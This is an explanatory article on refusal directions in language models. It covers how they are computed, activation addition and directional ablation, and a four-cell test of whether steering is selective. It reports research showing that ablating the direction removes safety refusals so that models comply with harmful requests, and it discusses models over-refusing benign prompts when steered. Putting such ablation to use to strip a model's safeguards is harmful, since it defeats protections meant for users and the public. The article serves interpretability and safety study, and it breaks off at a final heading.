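# Refusal Directions in Language Models: Why Steering Along Them Is Blunt, and How to Test Whether It Is Selective

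## What is a refusal direction, and what would selective steering be?

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which prompts the model refuses differ from prompts it answers. Chat assistants learn during training to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers can make a trained model decline more or less often by pushing its activations along the refusal direction while it produces a reply. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal state while leaving its prompt and weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. Steering along the refusal direction does change how often the model refuses, but it usually affects prompts where refusal should stay the same as well as those where it should change.

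### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next after a prompt, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Most current models are transformers, which compute these probabilities using a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Each layer then adds the outputs of two components to every vector. The attention component brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector by itself.

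Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term "residual stream" for the running total of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer takes its input from the stream, which does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Activations are the values that these vectors take on a particular prompt. Each activation is identified by its layer and token position. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used for their experiments in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,800 such vectors. Chat software wraps each request in a template that puts a few marker tokens between the end of the request and the start of the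 reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took their activations from those markers, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

Most researchers in the area work on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single one of the 2,560 coordinates need not mean anything.

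### From two sets of prompts to one direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference of means. Take a set of prompts that the model should refuse and a set that it should answer, run the model on both, and record the activation h at a fixed layer and position. Then average each set and subtract:

r = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the mean of h over the first set and μ₋ the mean of h over the second.

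Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute one candidate vector for every combination of layer and marker position. They then chose the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the average activation was (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8).

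The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to refusal. If the harmful prompts are longer or ruder, r includes that difference too. Itai and colleagues tried to limit this by building their prompts in pairs from a shared template, such as a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. Directions from such pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from separately collected sets did.

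Another way to get a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier (typically a logistic regression) that predicts from h which set a prompt came from. The probe learns a weight vector w and scores each activation by the dot product w·h, so w is a direction in the same space as the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a probe fits all the training activations and may separate the groups better.

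A direction that separates the data better does not necessarily steer the model better. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case where a second feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to that of the feature of interest. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the feature of interest to reduce interference from the second. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using directions built from true and false statements about cities, a shift along the difference of means moved the model's verdict on false statements 77% of the way to its verdict on true ones. A shift along the probe's direction moved it 13% of the way. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were closer, at 58% and 55%. These experiments concern truth, but the geometric argument also applies to refusal.

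### Adding a direction and removing one

Activation addition adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

Here α is the steering strength. The name comes from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which built its vectors from as little as one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In the two-dimensional example, a harmless prompt at the harmless average has h = (2, 1). With α = 5, steering moves it to h′ = (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), the harmful average. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction.

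Values of α can't be compared across studies or models. Arditi and colleagues add the difference of means at its full length, whereas others first scale it to length one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used that scaling and still needed a strength of 100 to reach near-total refusal on Google's Gemma-2-9B, while 2.5 was enough along most directions on Meta's Llama-3-8B.

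Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (r·h) r, with r of length one.

For h = (5, 5), the dot product r·h is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. For the harmless average (2, 1), r·h is 2, and the same calculation also gives (0.8, −0.6). The results match because the two averages differ only along r, so removing their components along r removes the whole difference.

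Ablation removes more from some activations than from others, while addition shifts every activation by the same vector. Adding (3, 4) moves the harmful prompt's activation from (5, 5) to (8, 9), and it shifts the harmless prompt's activation by the same amount. Any difference in the effect on the two prompts must come from where their activations started and how later layers process the shifted activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) also notes this dependence for steering in general.

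### What the word "refusal" covers

When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked it for three benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This counts as a refusal even though nobody would want it. The term "refusal" covers several behaviours that a steering experiment has to distinguish.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, draw the broadest line, between requests a model should not fulfil and requests it cannot. Declining to help with a crime falls on the first side. On the second side is declining what the model has no means of doing, such as transcribing a recording when it can only take in text.

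Abstention also belongs mostly with "cannot". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for any refusal to answer, including refusals on safety grounds. A narrower definition is more useful for asking whether steering affects one behaviour without the other. In this sense, a model abstains when it declines because the question has no determinate answer or because it does not know the answer. Itai and colleagues give an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. No model can know who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* because the novel does not exist.

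Over-refusal is the mistake of refusing a request that the model should have answered. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to annihilate the bed bugs in a house. The researchers attribute over-refusal to models' oversensitivity to particular words.

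These behaviours can be hard to tell apart from the text alone. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that share a template but call for refusal for different reasons. For instance, a model can't provide a fictional person's phone number, and it shouldn't provide a real person's private number. It could reply "I can't help with that" to either request.

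People can disagree about whether a response is a refusal. Three of the researchers on Joad and colleagues' paper labelled a model's responses to the 450 XSTest prompts and disagreed on about 11% of them. In one disputed response, the model said it could not give specific pest-control advice, then offered general information about bed bugs. Where the three agreed, an automatic classifier matched their label 96.3% of the time, and a search for stock phrases matched it 90.0% of the time. A small change in a measured refusal rate may therefore result as much from how responses are judged as from steering.

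### The four cells

Joad and colleagues sort test prompts into four cells, based on whether the model should refuse the prompt and whether it does refuse without steering. They label a prompt "harmful" if the model ought to decline it for any reason, so the label also covers incomplete and impossible requests.

| Cell | Prompt | Unsteered model | Aim: more refusal of harmful prompts | Aim: less over-refusal |
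|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR | Harmful | Refuses | Should stay refused | Guard: should stay refused |
| HC | Harmful | Answers | Target: should become refused | No change sought |
| BR | Benign | Refuses | No change sought | Target: should become answered |
| BC | Benign | Answers | Guard: should stay answered | Should stay answered |

The target cell holds the prompts whose responses the steering is meant to change, and the guard cell holds matched prompts whose responses it should leave unchanged. Each prompt keeps its label regardless of how the steered model responds. The same scheme works for abstention, with "unanswerable" and "answerable" in place of "harmful" and "benign".

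Sorting prompts by the model's unsteered behaviour makes the comparison fair. The model answers every prompt in HC and BC before steering, so the only possible change in either cell is towards refusal. That change corrects an error in HC and creates one in BC.

Steering is blunt if it changes the target and guard cells together, and selective if it changes the target cell while keeping any change in the guard cell within a margin set in advance. With a margin of two percentage points, an intervention that turned 40% of HC and 1% of BC into refusals would be selective. One that turned 40% of HC and 15% of BC into refusals would not, even though it affects HC more. These results apply only to the model, prompts and steering strength tested. They also measure only refusal, and a model could still answer every prompt in the guard cell but give worse answers.

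Without steering, Qwen3-4B refused all the harmful test prompts that Itai and colleagues gave it, so steering it towards refusal could only add refusals of harmless requests.

Joad and colleagues compute the usual refusal direction by subtracting the average of BC from the average of HR, two cells that differ both in the kind of prompt and in whether the model refuses. When they held the kind of prompt fixed by subtracting BC from BR, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This figure is rough, because benign refusals gave a less stable direction and the benign prompts that a model refuses are probably unusual in other ways too. Still, it suggests that a good part of the usual refusal direction represents harm.

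### Why a rise in refusals does not show selectivity

Suppose a test has 100 prompts in HC and 100 in BC, and steering produces 70 new refusals. If 65 are in HC and 5 in BC, steering has done roughly what its designer wanted. The same total could also come from 35 in each, which would mean steering had made the model more reluctant in general.

Reporting only the refusal rate on harmful prompts is no better, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Joad and colleagues ran a controlled test with 200 prompts, 50 in each of four cells. By design, the unsteered model refuses half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones, so its accuracy is 50%. Steering Gemma at a strength of 100 along a direction built from general safety prompts raised its refusal rate to 100% on both harmful and benign prompts. This corrected all 50 errors in HC but introduced 50 new ones in BC, so overall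 accuracy was still 50%.

A similar link appears among the four unsteered models that *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compared. Those that refused few safe prompts also tended to refuse relatively few unsafe ones. Four models is a small sample, but this pattern would be expected if models differ in their general readiness to refuse as well as in their ability to recognise harm. An intervention that increases only this readiness will always raise the refusal rate on harmful prompts.

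The gap between the two refusal rates is more informative than either rate alone, and it depends on steering strength. With the same safety direction at a strength of 10, Gemma refused 95% of harmful prompts and 25% of benign ones. Some of the apparent selectivity at weak strengths may have existed before steering. The test is designed so that the unsteered model refuses 50% of each set, and there is no obvious reason why steering towards refusal would lower the rate on benign prompts to 25%. In the corresponding Llama runs, a strength of zero gave 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for benign ones, rather than 50% for both. This is a reason to use a paired test, which compares each prompt's steered response with a fresh unsteered response to the same prompt.

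## What did the single-direction experiments establish?

The idea that one direction controls refusal comes from the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who reported finding such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. In an earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they proposed that many different harmful requests all activate one intermediate feature, which then makes the model refuse, whatever the topic. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer. The experiments support both predictions but give much less evidence on whether the direction affects only refusal.

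### How the researchers chose one direction

The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The harmful instructions came from three public collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions such as writing a Memorial Day speech. The researchers used another 32 prompts of each kind for validation, and none of these prompts appeared in the final tests. They did not match the harmful and harmless instructions in topic or wording.

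The researchers had many candidate directions to compare, at least 160 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, and generating full replies for each would have been slow. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few words, such as "I cannot", so they instead measured the probability p that a reply would start with the first token of such a phrase. They expressed p as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when a reply is as likely as not to start this way.

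Each candidate direction had to pass two checks on harmless validation prompts. Adding it had to make the model more likely than not to begin with a refusal, and ablating it had to leave the model's next-token predictions almost unchanged. Among the candidates that passed, the researchers chose the one whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful prompts. They excluded candidates from the last layers, where a direction might simply correspond to the words that open a refusal.

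This selection limits what the later tests can show. A direction that failed to induce refusal, or that disturbed harmless prompts, would have been excluded before those tests. They therefore show that the chosen direction keeps these properties on new prompts, but not that a typical difference between harmful and harmless prompts has them. At the time of the forum post, however, the researchers had selected directions only for how well ablation removed refusal, so selection can't explain why those directions also induced refusal when added.

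### The two tests

For the first test, Arditi and colleagues added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. This made the models refuse instructions that they rarely refused without steering. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list present continuous verbs because doing so would be "illegal and unethical". The effect varied in size between models. On the validation prompts, the average log-odds that a steered response would open with a refusal was 7.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, which makes refusal nearly certain, but 0.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is close to even odds.

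The forum post cites earlier work in which Zou and colleagues induced refusal this way. They added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by 8 percentage points.

In the second test, the researchers ablated the direction and gave the models 100 harmful instructions from ten categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and ablation sharply reduced refusal. The researchers scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a classifier that detects harmful content. The two scores can disagree, as when the ablated 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and instead explained why it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

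The ablated 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 could still repeat a sentence it normally uses to refuse when the researchers asked it to, so ablation did not work just by blocking particular words.

The paper reports no comparison with a random vector of the same magnitude. Adding a random vector seems unlikely to produce fluent refusals, but without that control it is unclear how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause.

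### What else changed when the direction was removed

To measure side effects, the researchers made the ablation permanent by editing the models' weights, then compared each model with its original on six benchmarks. On the five that cover general knowledge, science questions, common sense and school mathematics, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most differences were within noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on the mathematics test GSM8K and by 2 points on the knowledge test MMLU. Yi 34B also lost more than a point on two of these five benchmarks.

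The sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. If the scores were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 tries.

Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 replied that no conclusive evidence supports this, while the ablated version suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Removing the direction therefore changed a reply that corrected a false premise and was not a refusal in the usual sense.

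The researchers considered all their measures of general quality flawed in some way, and warned that the findings might not extend to models they had not tested. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tried ablation on four models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in the earlier models. Scores on harmless mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. In one set of runs with GPT-OSS-20B, about 40% of the reasoning chains never finished, compared with 2% without the intervention. Some looped or turned into gibberish. A fall in refusals alone would therefore be misleading, because a model in that state neither refuses nor answers.

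### Why ablation did less damage than subtraction

Ablation acts at every layer, but Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the direction from the activations only at the layer it came from. This reduced refusal about as much as ablation did but disturbed the models more on harmless text, as measured by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The table gives the loss on replies that each unmodified model wrote to harmless instructions.

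| Model | Unmodified | Direction ablated | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.656 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.169 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.147 | 0.162 | 0.380 |
| Yi 34B | 0.191 | 0.259 | 0.680 |

Subtraction raised this loss more than ablation did in all 13 models. The pattern was less consistent on the reference answers in the Alpaca dataset, where subtraction left the loss unchanged or slightly lower in four of the five Llama models.

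The researchers' explanation is that harmless prompts project close to zero on the direction, while harmful prompts have a large positive projection. Suppose a harmless prompt has a projection of 0 and a harmful one has a projection of 5. Ablation moves the harmful prompt to 0, where harmless prompts already are, and leaves the harmless one unchanged. Subtracting 5 also moves the harmful prompt to 0, but it pushes the harmless one to −5, where the model's activations rarely go in normal use.

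Harmless prompts do not necessarily have a component near zero along the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, ablation moved the harmless average from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is an arbitrary reference point. When they ablated the refusal direction in RWKV, a recurrent model rather than a transformer, it produced nonsense. It produced coherent text when they set the component to its average value on harmless prompts instead of to zero. In the two-dimensional example, that correction would leave the harmless average at (2, 1). The side effects of ablation are therefore mild in some models but not in all.

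### What the direction might represent

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and say that its meaning remains unclear. It might represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation. Both of their tests are compatible with the direction representing harm. If it carries the model's recognition of harm, ablating it would stop that information from reaching whatever produces the refusal, and adding it would make the model treat a request about verbs as harmful. Gemma's odd reasons for refusing harmless requests fit this explanation.

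Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, do not refuse harmful requests. But in the four base models that the researchers examined, activations on harmful prompts, unlike those on harmless ones, already lined up with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) computed a direction from the same kind of contrast in the base version of another model, OLMo-3. Its cosine similarity to the finished model's refusal direction was only 0.155, which suggests that later training built most of the refusal direction afresh. This is compatible with the earlier result, because harmful prompts can score higher along a direction that is not the main one separating them from harmless prompts. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 also reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly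 changed the model's moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75), so the direction does not represent all of the model's moral understanding.

### Sufficient, necessary or specific

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Selective steering also requires specificity, meaning that the direction affects only refusal, and necessity and sufficiency do not guarantee this. For example, a building's main circuit breaker can turn the kitchen light off and on, but it also turns the fridge off and on.

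*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The addition test is somewhat weaker, because it shows only that the direction is enough to cause refusal while the rest of the model runs normally. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also describes the risk that an edit can change behaviour through a route the model does not ordinarily use. The ablation test reduces this concern, because removing the same direction disrupts refusals that the model produces without steering.

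A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, which ablation tests directly. Passing the tests for both necessity and sufficiency is informative because a component can be necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example in which three components are each necessary for a model to recall a fact, but only one of them, a neuron that receives input from the other two, is sufficient to restore the answer. The refusal direction behaves more like that neuron, as the bottleneck hypothesis predicts.

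The evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal still depends on context. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, ablated Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter when run with their default system prompt, which tells them to be safe. Something other than the direction was still affecting their replies. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that such experiments show that intervening changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. They treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt, which an average effect does not establish. This objection seems weaker for language models than for most systems, since researchers can switch off random sampling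 and run the same prompt with and without ablation. Their point about uniqueness is harder to answer, because other pathways may produce the same behaviour. Joad and colleagues later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

The benchmarks and loss measurements partly test whether ablation is specific to refusal. They suggest that it leaves performance on most ordinary tasks intact, with TruthfulQA as the consistent exception. But no model would refuse most of the benchmark questions, so the results give little information about prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

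The addition test used benign prompts that the models normally answer (BC), which form the guard cell when the aim is to increase refusal of harmful prompts. Adding the direction made the models refuse these prompts, which shows both that the direction can cause refusal and that the refusal is indiscriminate. The ablation test used mostly harmful prompts that the models normally refuse (HR), the guard cell when the aim is to reduce over-refusal, and ablation changed the responses to these too. The matching target cells were almost empty because the unmodified models answered few of the harmful prompts and refused few of the harmless ones. These tests therefore could not have shown selectivity at any steering strength.

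## Does steering distinguish one kind of refusal from another?

The single-direction experiments used directions built from harmful requests, but chat models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that have no answer or that need abilities the models lack. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but adding almost any of these directions made models refuse harmful and benign requests alike. Removing a direction changed particular kinds of refusal more selectively, though not completely so.

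### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues drew prompts in 11 categories from four public datasets and computed a direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice the model is not qualified to give. The other four come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. These four are incomplete requests, questions whose answers can't be determined, tasks the model cannot do, and requests that treat the model as a person. Each direction is the difference of means between about 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 benign prompts that it answered.

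On Gemma, the average cosine similarity between two of these directions is about 0.55. The average is 0.71 between two safety directions, 0.64 between two of the four non-safety directions, and 0.42 between a safety direction and a non-safety one. The directions for hate speech and crime are the closest, at 0.92. Those for incomplete requests and XSTest, the over-refusal test, are almost at right angles, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain this spread, because directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.97 or more.

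Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions differ because of topic. Every category covered many subjects, so topic alone does not separate the categories. The source of the prompts does seem to matter. The direction for CoCoNot's own safety category has similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 with the four non-safety directions from that dataset, while the safety direction from another dataset, WildGuardMix, has similarities of only 0.13 to 0.31 with them. Some of the similarity among the CoCoNot directions may therefore come from the dataset's style.

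### The same trade-off at different strengths

To compare the directions, Joad and colleagues added each one while the model answered the 200 prompts of their four-cell test. At high strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones with every direction. Most directions had the same effect on Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests. With it, Llama refused only 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the benign ones, and Qwen refused 50% and 47%, about the same as without steering.

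If a model refuses everything, though, no direction can look more selective than another, so the results at intermediate strengths are more informative. The table shows some of them for Gemma.

| Direction built from | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Safety requests in CoCoNot | 30 | 99% | 56% |
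| Requests treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Requests treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Tasks the model has no means of doing | 60 | 95% | 69% |

At a strength of 30, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person looks much more selective than the crime direction, because it leads the model to refuse 38% of benign prompts rather than 66%. At twice that strength, its refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts almost match the crime direction's. The two directions seem to follow the same trade-off curve between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones, but the crime direction needs less strength to reach the same point. Comparing directions at a single strength can therefore make one look selective when it is only weaker. The curves are close but not identical. For example, the direction for tasks the model has no means of doing produced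 more over-refusal than the CoCoNot safety direction without making the model refuse more harmful prompts.

Weak steering was somewhat selective on Llama. At a strength of 1, the crime direction raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44% to 60% and refusal of benign prompts from 26% to 31%. At 2.5, both rates reached 100%. The figures for weak steering need checking because the reported accuracies don't match the refusal rates. Refusing 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of benign ones would give an accuracy of 59%, but the reported value is 71%.

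Joad and colleagues used the same 200 prompts for every direction and did not break the results down by category. The rates show that each direction affects benign prompts, but we can't tell from them whether a moderate push along the "incomplete request" direction affects incomplete requests more than dangerous ones.

### What changes is the reason given

The choice of direction more clearly affected how the models refused. When Joad and colleagues asked a model how to steal money from an old lady, steering along one direction made it reply that it was not a person and could not act in the real world. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand.

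They then used a language model to classify the reasons given in 25 steered responses per direction, all to harmful prompts that the model already refused without steering. On Gemma, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led it to cite its own limitations every time, and the direction for incomplete requests led it to call the request unclear in 76% of cases. The safety directions mostly produced objections about harm. The effect was weaker on Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced an objection about safety.

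The categories differ in content, so Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to invite another kind of refusal while keeping the topic. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's capabilities, the resulting direction raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited its capabilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewritings that instead invited safety refusals raised the number of those refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33 out of 50, a small change. The other two rewritings had no measurable effect. The wording of a refusal therefore depends partly on the direction, but an obviously harmful request tends to get a safety refusal anyway.

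Khindkar and Povarova (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They took ten prompts that Gemma-2-9B refuses because they ask about its hidden instructions, and added a direction built from harmful requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the prompts, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the figure stayed between 1.1 and 2.2, so it is unlikely that any large push would have changed the wording in the same way. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect, with phrases such as "as an AI" rising from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens.

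Son and colleagues wrote 213 groups of four matched prompts. Each group contains a request for something the model can't know, a request for something it shouldn't provide, and an answerable counterpart to each, such as a request for the phone number of a public library or a building's management office. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on each answerable prompt from those on its counterpart, then averaged the differences for each kind of request to get a knowledge direction and a safety direction. This design removes much of the difference in topic and style that complicates the comparison between Joad and colleagues' categories.

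The safety and knowledge directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their answerable counterparts classified the knowledge prompts correctly 80–86% of the time, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified the safety prompts correctly only 58–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first decides to refuse and then determines the reason in its last layers. The asymmetry would fit this account if the safety direction reflects more of the general decision to refuse and the knowledge direction more of the specific reason.

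When Son and colleagues added the directions to three of the models, however, each direction generally raised refusal on both kinds of answerable prompt. The effect was strong on Llama, moderate on Qwen and weak on Gemma. Both kinds of prompt are guard cells in the sense used here, so the intervention was blunt. To test whether steering changes the reason a model gives for refusing, they steered with only the part of each direction that the other lacks. The knowledge part made a refusal sound more like an admission of missing information, and the safety part made it sound more like an objection to harm. They give examples from one matched pair but no counts, so it is unclear how often this happens.

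Steering has similarly mixed effects in models that take images as well as text. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes a direction that made such models more likely to decline on the grounds that a picture lacked enough evidence. Steering along it also produced generic refusals that gave no such reason, and turned some existing refusals into answers. A count of total refusals would combine all three changes.

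### A shared set of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation. These networks rewrite an activation as a small number of active features from a large learned set, which had 16,384 features per layer in the ones used for Gemma. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as requests to transcribe audio. For each category, the researchers ranked features by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones.

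The rankings overlapped heavily. At the middle of the three layers Joad and colleagues examined, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, while two random lists would share about 60. They conclude that refusal has a common core, plus a smaller number of features tied to particular styles or subjects.

The size of this core is uncertain. The reported count of 893 features that appear in all 11 lists at this layer can't be right if two of the lists share only 767. The length of the lists may also exaggerate the overlap. According to Khindkar and Povarova, an autoencoder of this kind has only about 91 features active at a time, so a list of 1,000 probably contains many that hardly distinguish the prompts.

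The steering experiments give better evidence for a common core because they used only the top ten features for each category. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions these features write to the residual stream and steered with the average. On Gemma, this again raised refusal of harmful and benign prompts together for every category, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. On Llama, some of these directions made the model refuse benign prompts more often than harmful ones. The crime direction led it to refuse 98% of benign prompts and 59% of harmful ones.

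The meanings of individual features are less certain. The researchers had GPT-4 label each feature from the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 linked one feature to harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but to unsupported media formats when given only CoCoNot examples. The feature may respond to both kinds of prompt, or the labels may reflect the examples more than the feature. If refusal features do mix harm with inability, it would be harder to steer one kind of refusal by choosing features by their labels.

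### Ablation separates the categories better

Directional ablation gave different results. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction and tested the models on 47 prompts per category, all of which the unmodified Gemma refuses. With the direction removed, Gemma refused none of the prompts about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, and at most 15% in each of the other safety categories. It still refused between 34% and 45% of the prompts in each of the four non-safety categories.

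The other two models showed a similar but less regular pattern. In three of the non-safety categories, refusal rates stayed between 28% and 49%, but for incomplete requests they were 11% on Llama and 15% on Qwen. Llama still refused 43% of the CoCoNot safety prompts, about as many as in most non-safety categories. These figures are harder to interpret than Gemma's because Joad and colleagues selected the prompts by Gemma's behaviour, so Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of them before ablation.

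Ablation therefore distinguished the categories better than addition did, but it was not selective. Before ablation, Gemma refused every prompt except the benign ones. Removing a safety direction also removed 55–66% of its refusals in categories that have little to do with safety. The benign prompts add little information because Gemma already answered all of them.

The outcome also depends on how researchers build the direction. In a separate test on prompts pooled from all the categories, ablating any one of the 11 category directions removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, so the safety direction in the main ablation test seems not to have been one of these. On Qwen, the category directions removed from 1% to 74% of refusals. Adding any one of the 11 makes Gemma refuse, but ablating one leaves most of its refusals in place, possibly because the rest of the shared core can still produce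 a refusal.

Khindkar and Povarova also found signs of selectivity when they removed sparse autoencoder features instead of a whole direction, though they tested only 10 to 20 prompts per category.

### Refusals that the user asks for

Some kinds of refusal may need more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably control it. Adding the directions should induce the behaviour, and ablating them should suppress it. Using more directions should help up to that number and make little difference beyond it. The model's responses must also stay coherent.

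They compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One was ordinary refusal of harmful requests. The other, which they call refusal in general contexts, occurs when a model declines a harmless request, such as explaining nuclear fusion, because it has been instructed to refuse everything. This is narrower than the name suggests, and does not include abstaining from a question with no answer.

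Ablating one direction suppressed safety refusals about as well as ablating two, three or five. With instructed refusals, ablating even five directions failed to suppress refusal on Llama, and on Qwen it changed some refusals but also made many responses incoherent. Ablating the safety directions also did little to suppress instructed refusals, which supports the view that ablation can suppress some kinds of refusal while leaving others mostly intact.

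Five well-chosen directions might still work on instructed refusal where these five failed, so the comparison does not show that it needs six or more. Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, but took the others from complete exchanges in which the model refused or complied. The results could differ because of the kind of refusal or because of how the team obtained the directions. A model told to refuse also has the instruction in its prompt throughout, so later layers can draw on it again even after ablation removes some of its effects.

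Their measure also can't detect bluntness when the directions are added. It counts refusing a harmless request as a success, since the aim is to show that the directions can induce refusal. "One-dimensional" here means that one direction is enough to control refusal, and doesn't specify which prompts that direction affects.

### Correct refusals and mistaken ones

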